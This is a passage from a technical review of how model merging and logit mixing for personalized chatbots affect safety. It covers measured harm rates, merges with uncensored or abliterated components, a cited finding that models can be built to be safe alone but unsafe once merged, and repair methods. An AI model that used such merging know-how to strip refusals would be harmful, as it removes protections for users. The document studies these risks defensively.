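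Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear mode connectivity "currently lacks full theoretical guarantees" and rely on experiments. Longer training might drive the components too far apart, but interpolation still worked well when they doubled the number of training epochs for news summarization and image captioning. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the loss barrier grows with training time but stays below 0.35 even at the longest duration it plots, five times its baseline duration. The components there used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original parameters, and the paper credits this restriction with keeping them close together. If the loss is the usual average per token, a barrier of 0.35 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 30 percent. That drop may be moderate for someone merging skills, but it is too large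 for anyone to assume that a harm rate measured on the components still applies to the merged model.

### Experiments with safety-related rewards

In the experiment closest to a chatbot provider's situation, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, as an assistant. They used prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and up to four reward models. When they interpolated between two of the resulting networks, the rewards lay above the straight line between the endpoints, as Hypothesis 1 requires. They also averaged all four networks equally and found that the method could balance four rewards.

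The task description specifies harmless answers, but all four reward models score whether an answer is adequate overall, and none scores harm separately. The reward models differ mainly in architecture and training procedure. The component models were therefore trained toward almost the same goal, which is an easy case for interpolation. The answers were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, too short for most detailed instructions for dangerous activities.

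A mixture's output can contain claims that are absent from its components' outputs. Rame and colleagues interpolated between two news summarizers, one rewarded for completeness and one for faithfulness to the article, and published sample summaries of a report about vigilante mobs in Malawi who were killing suspected vampires. With coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8 on the faithfulness model, the interpolated models wrote that the mobs arrested suspected vampires. Neither component's summary mentions an arrest. These are single samples, and a component might have produced the same claim on another attempt. The summaries remain fluent at every coefficient shown, and the general quality scores that Rame and colleagues report change smoothly along the path, so a provider relying on those scores would not notice a new and possibly false claim.

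A second experiment trained simulated humanoid robots to walk. The "risky" reward was the robot's speed, and the "cautious" reward was its speed minus a penalty on the size of its movements. On both rewards, interpolated robots scored higher than the average of the two original robots' scores, although a robot trained directly on the equal combination did slightly better. This result supports Hypothesis 1 outside language, but "cautious" here means using less force. The reward has no term for falls or damage, and the robots did not have to meet a shared safety limit.

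The least favorable result for interpolation comes from image generation. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on two rewards for aesthetic quality, and interpolation gave better trade-offs than training on combinations of them. They then added a third reward, a detector for "nsfw" (not safe for work) images. The detector estimates an image's safety by comparing the image with a list of unsafe words in a shared numerical representation of text and images. With all three rewards, the interpolated network scored below a network trained on the three together.

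They suspect the cause is a conflict between the rewards, because the detector flags low-quality images less often. A model can raise its safety score by making worse pictures, which the other two rewards penalize. They expect interpolation to work less well when rewards are fully opposed. Opposed rewards would push the weights further apart, and their curvatures would probably differ more, which loosens the bound in Lemma 3. As a remedy, they suggest first training one network on all the rewards together, then starting each specialized component from that network.

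This experiment compares the interpolated network with one trained on the combined reward. A provider would need to know whether the mixture produced more unsafe images than its least safe component, which the experiment does not establish. It suggests, however, that the favorable results with similar rewards may not extend to safety, because refusing a request and satisfying it are often opposed goals.

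### Personalized Soups

Jang and colleagues applied the same idea to preferences chosen to conflict. They started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and trained one component for each of six preferences. GPT-4 supplied the training comparisons by judging pairs of answers on one preference at a time. For each of the eight combinations of three preferences, they averaged the weights of the matching components.

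For each of 50 open-ended prompts and each preference combination, a judge compared the answers of two methods on all three preferences, and the method that won on more of them won the comparison. Ties did not count. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models had the highest average win rate against the five other methods, at 55.2 percent. With 24 crowdworkers as judges, they won 55.3 percent and came second to a single model trained on all eight combinations, which won 58.7 percent. On general helpfulness, the merged models did about as well as the original Tulu-7B.

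None of these win rates measures harmlessness. A win rate is also relative, so one method can win even when both give dangerous answers. Fifty prompts are also too few to establish a low harm rate. If a merged model had answered all 50 without harm, its true harm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

One of the six preferences was for answers given "in an unfriendly manner", and Jang and colleagues later added sassy and sarcastic styles. They needed to train only two new components, but this doubled the number of combinations from eight to sixteen, so each new component creates several untested combinations. An unfriendly model may be harmless when it explains photosynthesis but not when it answers someone in distress, and the effect may depend on which other components the provider merges with it.

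### The best compromise may lie off the path

Rame and colleagues' second working hypothesis is that the interpolated networks include the best achievable trade-offs. If so, for any preference coefficients, some set of interpolation coefficients gives the optimal network for that user. Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this does not hold in general. For the standard KL penalty and nearly all of the related penalties they consider, there is a network, a reference model, rewards and preference coefficients for which no interpolated network is optimal. They add that even when an optimal interpolation exists, its coefficients can depend on the preferences in a complicated way, so using the preference coefficients as the interpolation coefficients may give a poor result.

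The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are among language models. It also concerns optimality, not safety, and missing the optimum could make a model safer when the optimum is a harmful compromise. But interpolation is less predictable for the provider, because logit mixing at least approximates training on the combined reward, while an interpolated network may match neither that training nor an average of the components.

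### When interpolation equals logit mixing

In one case the result of interpolation is known exactly. Shi and colleagues consider components that are identical except for their last layer, which is linear. This layer multiplies the network's internal summary of the text, a list of numbers h, by a matrix W to produce the logits. All the components compute the same h, so

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i W_i\Big)h=\sum_i a_i\,(W_i h)$$

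If the components differ only in their last-layer matrices, averaging those matrices gives the same logits as averaging the components' logits. Weight interpolation is then identical to logit mixing at every token and has the same failures. In the pharmacist's example, two components with harm rates of 4.7 percent yield a mixture at 78.7 percent, and last layers that assign the example's logits to the three responses reproduce this result. No general theorem can therefore guarantee that interpolation keeps a model within a harm limit that its components meet, even in this restricted case.

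The same example can pass the test that Rame and colleagues apply. At the equal mixture, Hypothesis 1 requires an average of at least 5.1 on both expertise and brevity, and the mixture scores 6.6 on each because it gives the harmful response, which earns 7 on both. A provider that plotted the two rewards would see the mixture well above the straight line, even though the harm rate had risen almost seventeenfold. Connectivity on the training rewards is therefore no evidence of connectivity on harm, so the harm rate needs to be measured separately.

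Shi and colleagues also describe a failure in self-attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves their product, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. But averaging a network equally with its sign-reversed copy makes both matrices zero, so the affected layer attends equally to all the earlier text.

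The two components in this case give identical answers to every prompt, so they would pass or fail any harm test together, but their average is a different and probably broken model. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. Still, the case proves that testing the components' outputs, however thoroughly, is not enough to establish that an interpolated network is safe. The provider also has to know something about the weights or test the mixture itself.

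### Later soup methods

To improve the trade-offs that interpolation offers, *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains each component model on a blend of all the rewards, with one dominant. With two objectives, for instance, one component might train on 60 percent helpfulness and 40 percent harmlessness, and the other on the reverse.

An example with two quadratic rewards and a two-parameter network shows the benefit of training components on blended rewards. The best weights are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second. For a user who values both equally, the best compromise is (2, −0.6). Averaging the two specialized solutions gives (2, 0), which is off by 0.6 in the second weight because the second reward is four times as steep in that direction. Averaging components trained on 60–40 blends of the rewards gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise.

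Blending should also help with safety, since every component now receives some training for harmlessness. The merging step can undo this. Xie and colleagues choose the interpolation coefficients so that the components' blends add up to the user's preferences. For a user who wants only helpfulness, the 60–40 blends require coefficients of 3 and −2:

$$3\times(0.6,\;0.4)\;-\;2\times(0.4,\;0.6)\;=\;(1,\;0)$$

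The system takes three times the weights of the helpfulness-leaning component and subtracts twice those of the harmlessness-leaning one, which cancels the harmlessness training that both received. The result lies outside the line segment between the two components, so even a proof that the whole segment was safe would not cover it. The coefficients stay non-negative only if the user's preference for helpfulness is between 40 and 60 percent with 60–40 blends, or between 20 and 80 percent with 80–20 blends.

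Xie and colleagues also push the merged network further from the reference model, by 10 to 50 percent of the distance it has already moved. A provider that wants to rely on interpolation would have to omit this step and restrict users to preferences that keep the coefficients non-negative. Going far outside the segment is risky. When Shi and colleagues merged models trained for helpfulness and safety using coefficients of 5 and −4, the resulting network just repeated a single word.

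Bone Soups includes harmlessness, as scored by a reward model, among its objectives. On the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume is 1.24, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of models covers. A set with a high value can still include very helpful models with low harmlessness scores, so hypervolume doesn't test whether every mixture meets a minimum harmlessness score. Xie and colleagues evaluated the answers only with automatic evaluators, not human judges.

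In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed interpolation coefficients are inadequate because the best mixture for a risky prompt differs from the best one for a safe prompt. They instead add a small network, the *gating network*, which takes the model's internal state as input and sets new coefficients for each layer as the model processes a prompt. An evolutionary search produces a population of gating networks with different trade-offs, and the system picks the one that best fits the user.

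This flexibility could improve safety if the gating network relied on the safest component for dangerous requests. But the convexity argument no longer applies at all, because it concerns a single network on a straight line between components, and here the combination changes with the prompt and from layer to layer. A harm rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

One of their tasks trades off helpfulness against a safety score, and they show answers to a request for help hacking into a computer network. With all the preference on safety, the system only refuses. With equal preferences, it refuses and suggests legitimate resources on network security. With all the preference on helpfulness, it follows the user's setting and begins to explain how an attack works, and its safety score falls from 0.79 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

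Kong and colleagues warn that someone with access to the components could easily obtain a less safe configuration in this way. They present the system as a research framework and advise retesting a selected gating network before using it in any new domain. They also argue that the components' safety is an upper limit on the safety of any mixture. A provider needs a lower limit, which their theorems don't supply.

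Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) directly measured harm in Rewarded Soups in *Swiss-Knife*, a paper on a rival method. They trained components for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested several ways of combining them at seven settings, with 120 prompts each. They used a larger language model to judge the answers for toxicity and harmfulness. Rewarded Soups had an average safety score of 0.964 out of 1, slightly below the starting model's 0.975.

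The average covers settings with very different results. With all the preference on harmlessness, Rewarded Soups scored 0.998 for safety but only 0.408 for answer quality, which Karmakar and colleagues attribute to refusing almost everything. That setting is the harmlessness component alone. The other six settings average about 0.958 for safety. Two of those six are also single components, so only four of the seven settings are mixtures, and an average over all seven cannot show whether any mixture was less safe than its least safe component.

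## Measured harm in merged models, and merging rules that limit it

Several teams have directly measured harm in merged models. Some combined models that were all fairly safe, some merged a safe model with an unsafe one, and some averaged a safety-trained model with the pretrained model it was built from. Only merges of safe components test whether a safety guarantee survives merging. If one component is unsafe, the components have no shared guarantee, and the experiment measures how much of that component's harmfulness reaches the merged model.

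Most of these teams work with *task vectors*, each of which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its starting model. A merge multiplies each task vector by a merge coefficient and adds the results to the starting model. If the coefficients are non-negative and sum to at most one, this is weight interpolation with the starting model as a component. But many merging rules edit the task vectors first. *TIES* discards small changes and, where components would move a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. *DARE* discards changes at random and scales up the rest. The resulting networks generally lie off the straight lines between components, so the convexity argument for interpolation does not cover them.

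### Merges of safe components

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five components from each of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. One component learned from data on helpfulness, one on honesty, one on harmlessness, and two on helpfulness combined with honesty or harmlessness. They merged the five components with 13 rules and measured safety on SaladBench, a set of harmful requests where a higher score means a safer model.

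The Llama-3 components scored between 89.83 and 92.36. Plain weight averaging scored 91.72, slightly above the components' mean of 91.10, and Rewarded Soups scored 90.86. Three rules produced models that scored below the least safe component:

- TSVM, which merges the main directions of change in each layer, scored 89.43.
- TIES scored 89.13.
- DELLA-TIES, which adds random discarding to TIES, scored 87.95.

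If a provider had checked all five components and promised a minimum score of 89.8, three of the 13 merges would have fallen below it. The shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.7 points may be noise, since there is only one result per rule and model, but the 1.9-point shortfall for DELLA-TIES is harder to dismiss as noise. With Mistral, every merge stayed within the components' range of 74.84 to 85.43, and DELLA-TIES scored 82.00, so a rule that works on one model family may fail on another.

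The failure would not be visible in the same study's overall harmlessness score, which averages SaladBench with OR-Bench, a test of whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. DELLA-TIES raised Llama-3's OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 70.02. The merged model's harmlessness average therefore rose by about a third, the second-largest gain of any merge, although its SaladBench score was the lowest in the comparison. Fewer needless refusals are a benefit, but a provider with a limit on harm has to look at the two scores separately.

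In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three chat models with a version of itself trained on mathematics, a harmless skill. They gave every merged model 400 directly worded harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. Each row of the table gives the harm rates along one interpolation path, using plain addition of the task vector. A coefficient of 0 is the original chat model and a coefficient of 1 is the mathematics model.

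| Chat model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On Qwen and Llama, no mixture was more harmful than the worse endpoint, and every mixture was less harmful than linear interpolation between the endpoints would predict. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement over the original models to errors by the judges, mainly on requests for copyrighted text. Harm probably varies less along the true paths than these figures suggest, but there is still no sign that intermediate mixtures are more harmful than both endpoints.

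Mistral answered almost half of the requests harmfully before any merging, so it was never a safe component, but its path still tests two limits on harm that a provider might promise. The first is the average of the components' harm rates. Rame and colleagues' Hypothesis 1, applied to safety, would put the rate at a coefficient of 0.4 no higher than 55.1 percent, but the measured rate was 62.0 percent, about seven points higher. The second, weaker limit is the worse component's rate, which held almost exactly. The highest rate on the path exceeded the mathematics model's by one answer out of 400.

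Ma and colleagues repeated the measurements with TIES, a combination of DARE and TIES, and another linear rule. Results from the four rules never differed by more than 3.5 points, so the choice of rule mattered less here than in Yang and colleagues' merges of five components. The rules give similar results with a single task vector because no second component shifts a parameter in the opposite direction.

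Harmless training data does not ensure a harmless merge, so a provider that judges components only by the subject of their training data can miss a problem. When the team merged a Qwen model trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, at a coefficient of 0.6, the harm rate rose from 20 to 28 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, so the increase may come from the component rather than the merging.

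These results are mildly encouraging for plain interpolation between two safe models, but they are too coarse to confirm a strict limit. With 400 prompts, a harm rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. The component models' harm rates on these deliberately harmful requests were also many times higher than the 1 percent limit a provider might set.

### One unsafe component

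*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was, by its own account, the first study of safety in merged models. Hammoud and colleagues merged general chat models with specialist models that had much weaker safety training. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and used an automatic judge, Llama Guard 2, to determine the percentage of safe answers.

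Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 97.9 percent on safety, and OpenBioLLM, a biology specialist, scored 48.3. The team merged them using many settings of TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, and kept the merges that were best at biology. These scored between 82.3 and 89.3 on safety. For Mistral (91.5) and the science specialist MAmmoTH (64.8), the corresponding merges scored between 72.7 and 75.1. In both pairs, the merges were much less safe than the chat model but safer than the specialist.

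The results were worse when an automatic search, EvoMM, chose the coefficients using only examples of the specialist skill. Merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 61.6 with TIES and 60.6 with DARE-TIES, both below the less safe component. Adding a third model, WizardMath (80.0), lowered the scores to 49.1 and 48.3, much further below the least safe component (65.0).

A third method, LM-Cocktail, is closest to what a personalization service would do, because it takes a weighted average with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Its merge of the three models scored 62.3, again below the 65.0 of the least safe component. With 1,733 prompts, chance could explain a gap of 2.7 points but not one of 16. Hammoud and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that merges with edited task vectors can be less safe than every component, but only weak evidence that plain averages can be.

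Ma and colleagues also merged each chat model with an "uncensored" version of itself, from which somebody had removed the tendency to refuse. The harm rates for plain addition were:

| Chat model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

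No mixture was more harmful than the uncensored model. A 20 percent share of the uncensored model added only about one point to Llama's harm rate and seven to Qwen's. Llama's harm rate stayed below the straight line between the original and uncensored models' rates, whereas Qwen's rose above it and, at an 80 percent share, almost matched the uncensored model's. A provider therefore can't assume that a small share of an unsafe component is tolerable for every model.

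Ma and colleagues cite other research from 2026, which found that people can deliberately build models that are safe individually but unsafe once merged. Testing each model separately is therefore not enough to show that models from an untrusted source are safe to merge.

### An aligned model and its unaligned base

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged chat models with the pretrained models they came from. Chat training tends to make models overconfident, and averaging reduces this by moving the model partway back towards its pretrained version. Because this also partly reverses the safety training, they tested the safety of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B at nine coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. They used ToxiGen, a hateful-language benchmark where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, where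 lower scores are safer.

| Share of the chat model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma, WMDP | 56.2 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, WMDP | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss on ToxiGen comes at the first step away from the chat model, a merge of 90 percent chat model and 10 percent pretrained model. Gemma's score falls from 86.4 to 58.2 at this step, while linear interpolation between the chat and pretrained scores would give 82.1. Qwen loses its entire advantage over the pretrained model at the same step. Gemma's instruction-following score barely changes, from 77.1 to 76.2 under the team's main merging rule, so someone trying out the merge would see almost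 the same behavior as the original chat model and have no reason to suspect the drop on ToxiGen.

The ToxiGen scores may reflect how well a model recognizes hate speech and answers in the required form more than how often it produces hate speech. Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a measure of toxic generation, but in the standard version included in their evaluation software, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful. The conclusion about the path still holds, because a small change in the weights removed almost all of the score the chat model had gained through training.

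Hu and colleagues claim that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", where the base model is the pretrained one. Extended to any set of components, this claim would give providers the rule they need, that a mixture is never less safe than its least safe component. Their own measurements fit the claim only loosely. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either endpoint, and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more than the pretrained model, which was the worse endpoint.

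The gaps are small and may be noise. Neighboring merges are nearly the same network, so nine shortfalls in a row are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. But the rise on WMDP has a plausible cause. The paper's main finding is that merged models often answer more questions correctly than either parent. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Gemma scored 42.4 before chat training and 39.8 after it, while the merge at 0.4 scored 44.3. A merge that recovers general knowledge will probably recover some hazardous knowledge too, so when a harm test measures competence, the same gains that make interpolation attractive can make the model less safe.

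No theorem supports the word "inherently" either. The pharmacist's example rules out such a theorem even for networks that differ only in their last layer, and Hammoud and colleagues measured merges that were much less safe than their least safe component. Hu and colleagues also argue that merging gives nobody access to anything worse, because the pretrained models are already public. That argument doesn't help a provider that is responsible for what its own product tells users, and Hu and colleagues themselves insist on thorough safety testing before anyone deploys a merge.

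### Preference vectors

The merges so far had fixed ingredients, and only their proportions varied. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, designed a merge with a separate strength control for each preference. For harmlessness, they train one model to prefer the less harmful of two answers and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the more harmful one. The *preference vector* is the difference between the two models' weights:

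$$\phi_{\text{harmless}}=\theta_{\text{harmless}+}-\theta_{\text{harmless}-}$$

They build a vector for helpfulness in the same way and add both to the starting model, each multiplied by an adjustable strength η:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}}+\eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

When both strengths are 1, the deliberately unhelpful and harmful models have coefficients of −1. The merged model lies outside the region between its components, as it does with the negative coefficients in Bone Soups.

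Liang and colleagues scored harmlessness with the cost model from Safe RLHF, reversing the sign so that scores above zero count as safe. With both preference vectors at strength 1, the score was 3.59 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 3.25 for one with 8 billion, and 2.47 for Mistral-7B. Rewarded Soups with equal coefficients was safer by this measure on all three models, scoring 4.76, 5.57 and 2.90. Part of that advantage may come from refusing too often, since its average refusal score on ordinary factual questions was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for preference vectors.

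The team tested the controls on the 8-billion-parameter model with 25 combinations of strengths from −1 to +1. Both scores changed fairly smoothly in the expected directions. This is useful for personalization, but a smooth change can still take a model across a safety limit. A negative harmlessness strength adds the effect of training on harmful answers, and the paper presents lower harmlessness as a legitimate choice for users. A provider that follows Kirk and colleagues' tiers would have to keep the harmlessness strength fixed and let users adjust only the other controls.

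Fixing that strength does not hold harmlessness constant. The team added a vector for emotionally supportive counseling and another for "AI-like" answers, in which the model acknowledges being an AI and keeps a professional tone. The 3-billion-parameter model then scored as follows:

| Vectors added to the starting model | Harmlessness |
|---|---|
| None | −2.27 |
| Helpful, harmless | 3.59 |
| Helpful, harmless, AI-like | 3.46 |
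| Helpful, harmless, counseling | 2.91 |
| Helpful, harmless, counseling, AI-like | 3.16 |

Adding the counseling vector lowered harmlessness by 0.68 points, even though a preference for supportive answers has no obvious connection with danger. The AI-like vector lowered it by 0.12, and both vectors together lowered it by 0.42, less than the counseling vector alone. All of these averages remain on the safe side of zero. A provider therefore can't estimate the combined effect of several preferences by measuring each one separately and adding the results.

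### Choosing coefficients with safety data

Hammoud and colleagues change how they search for merging coefficients but keep the merging rule itself. They use an uncensored model to write harmful questions, have the models being merged answer them, and keep the refusals as target answers. They add these questions and refusals to examples of the models' specialist skills, then search for coefficients that do well on both.

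When Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM were merged with TIES, the method raised the share of safe answers from 79.8 to 96.0 percent, and accuracy in biology rose slightly, from 73.2 to 73.6. For the three-model merge with DARE-TIES, safety rose from 48.3 to 81.1 percent. The method was less successful where the search had less freedom. With LM-Cocktail's plain average of the three models, safety rose only from 62.3 to 65.3 percent, barely above that of the least safe component.

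This method is hard to use for personalization because it achieves safety by choosing the coefficients, which are supposed to express the user's preferences. A provider could search only settings close to what the user wants, but it might find no safe setting there. It would also have to repeat the search, which generates and tests many candidate merges, for each new group of preferences.

### Repairing the weights

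Other methods change the weights of a model that has already been merged or fine-tuned. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on chat models that had become less safe when fine-tuned on mathematics or medicine. These were single fine-tuned models, not mixtures for different users, but the methods could in principle apply to either.

The simplest repair adds back a safety direction. In RESTA, the developer trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, takes the resulting change in the weights, and subtracts a fraction of it from the model being repaired. Preference vectors use the same arithmetic. The method's weakness is that it changes every layer, including those that hold the new skill.

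A second approach, *projection*, splits a change in the weights into a part that lies along safety directions and a part that does not, and keeps only one of them. Suppose a layer has two parameters, the first is the safety direction, and fine-tuning has changed the layer by (3, 4). Projecting onto the safety direction keeps (3, 0), while projecting off it keeps (0, 4). SafeLoRA finds its directions by comparing a chat model with its pretrained version, and projects onto them on the theory that changes in these directions preserve the safety training. It projects only the layers where the fine-tuning change departs too far from these directions.

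*SafeMERGE* uses a similar test but a gentler correction. For each layer, let ΔW_f be the change from fine-tuning, ΔW_s the change in a model that the developer has trained specifically for safety, and C the projection onto the safety directions. The rule measures how closely the fine-tuned change agrees in direction with its own projection:

$$\rho=\cos(\Delta W_f,\;C\,\Delta W_f)$$

If ρ is at or above a threshold τ, the layer stays as it is. If ρ is lower, the rule replaces the change with a blend of the two models:

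$$\Delta W=\alpha\,\Delta W_f+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

SafeMERGE worked best on the Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on mathematics with a threshold of 0.75 and a blend with 80 percent of the fine-tuned change. With these settings, it altered 29 of the 64 layers that fine-tuning had changed. The next table compares the repairs on that model and on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to answer medical questions. Harm is the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

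| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harm | Medical accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8 | 11.3 | 55.2 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 78.2 | 28.3 | 72.6 | 12.5 |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 | 57.1 | 5.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 71.4 | 10.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 72.2 | 8.1 |

RESTA restored most of the lost safety but also undid nearly all of the learning. SafeLoRA kept the skill but left much of the harm. SafeMERGE kept the skill and reduced harm substantially, although the medical model still gave more unsafe answers than the original. SafeMERGE also requires the developer to tune both α and τ and to train the extra safety model, which took at most 2,500 examples and can be reused for several tasks. Djuhera and colleagues tuned α and τ on benchmarks that also appear in the final comparison, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works.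 Blending the layers with TIES instead of a plain average gave the mathematics model a harm rate of 12.9 percent, higher than the original chat model's, and lost almost all of the new skill.

Ma and colleagues' *SubSafe-Merge* removes the part of each task vector that lies along a safety direction. This direction is the difference between a chat model and an "abliterated" copy, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. SafeLoRA instead discards changes outside its safety directions, so the two methods rest on nearly opposite assumptions about which weight changes damage safety.

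At a merge coefficient of 0.6, SubSafe-Merge reduced the harm rate of the uncensored Qwen merge from 46.0 to 18.2 percent, about the level of the original chat model. The rate fell from 30.7 to 18.0 percent for the Llama merge and from 59.0 to 48.0 percent for the Mistral merge, and math scores stayed within two points. The test favored the method, however, because the uncensored models had lost their refusals through the same kind of edit used to find the safety direction. About 99 percent of the damage therefore lay along that direction.

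With other components the repair was partial or had no effect. One Qwen model had become uncensored through ordinary fine-tuning, and its task vector hardly overlapped with the safety direction. The repair lowered its merge's harm rate only from 47 to 45 percent. For an abliterated model with a 32 percent overlap, the rate fell from 62 to 42 percent, still twice that of the original chat model. For the harmless-looking Alpaca component, it went from 28 to 29 percent. The Alpaca case is the most relevant to a provider that trains its own components, because any damage from them is likely to be a side effect of ordinary training, not a deliberate removal of refusals.

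Ma and colleagues also tried a version of SafeMERGE that cancels the change in any layer that overlaps too much with the safety direction. On the favorable Qwen merge, it canceled the change in 57 of 339 layers, and the harm rate was 16.5 percent, about the same as with SubSafe-Merge.

### Repairs across a range of coefficients

A personalization service needs a repair that works at every setting it offers. The existing tests cover very different ranges:

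| Method | Model or merge in the test | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data in the search (Hammoud and colleagues) | Merges with less safe specialists | One set of coefficients per merge, chosen by the search |
| RESTA | Single fine-tuned models | Strengths from 0.1 to 0.5; main results at the best one |
| SafeLoRA | Single fine-tuned models | Thresholds from 0.1 to 1; main results at one |
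| SafeMERGE | Single fine-tuned models | Range of thresholds and blends; main results at one tuned setting per model |
| SafeMERGE variant (Ma and colleagues) | One merge with an uncensored model | Merge coefficient of 0.6 only, with three thresholds |
| SubSafe-Merge | Merges with several components | Merge coefficient of 0.6 only |
| Preference vectors | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 25 combinations on one model; strengths of 1 on the others |

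A provider needs tests that vary the mixture while keeping the repair fixed, which differ from tests that vary the repair's strength on one fixed model. Only the test of preference vectors comes close, and it measures how average harmlessness changes but doesn't compare it with a limit.

The algebra of the repairs gives some idea of how they would behave. Projection is linear, so for plain addition of task vectors τ_i with merge coefficients λ_i,

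$$P\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\tau_i\Big)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,P\,\tau_i$$

where P is the projection off the safety direction. A provider could project each component's task vector once, and every mixture of them would then leave the protected direction untouched, whatever coefficients a user chose. This is a real guarantee for all mixtures, but it concerns the weights and not the harm rate, and the Alpaca merge is a case where harm rose without much change in the protected direction. It also fails for rules such as TIES that edit the task vectors in ways that depend on the other components, unless the provider projects after the editing.

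Two components can each pass SafeMERGE's threshold while their mixture fails it. Suppose they change a layer by (2, 1) and (−1.8, 1), where the first number is the part along the safety direction. Their values of ρ are 0.89 and 0.87, so both pass a threshold of 0.75 and SafeMERGE leaves the layer unchanged in each. Their equal mixture changes the layer by (0.1, 1), because the parts along the safety direction nearly cancel and the other parts do not. Its ρ is 0.10, far below the threshold. Checking only the components would miss this layer, so a provider would have to rerun the layer test for each mixture. The test takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but the repaired mixture is a new network whose harm rate has not been measured.

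## Mixing next-token predictions during decoding

Logit mixing combines output probabilities rather than weights, so the algebra of response probabilities applies again. Shi and colleagues call their version *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), where decoding means choosing a response token by token. They derive why a provider would multiply the components' probabilities and what the resulting mixture optimizes.

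### Why the probabilities multiply

An ideally trained component gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r_i/β), rescaled to sum to one. The ideal model for a user with preference coefficients w_i has the same form, with the user's combined reward in the exponent. The provider doesn't need the reward models to compute it, because r_i/β equals the logarithm of π_i/π_ref, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this for each reward gives

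$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\;\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

The reference model cancels because the coefficients sum to one.

The result requires all components to share the same reference model and β. Suppose a provider trains its harmlessness component with β = 2 and the others with β = 1. The stronger penalty keeps the harmlessness component closer to the reference model, so every mixture gives harmlessness half the coefficient the user chose.

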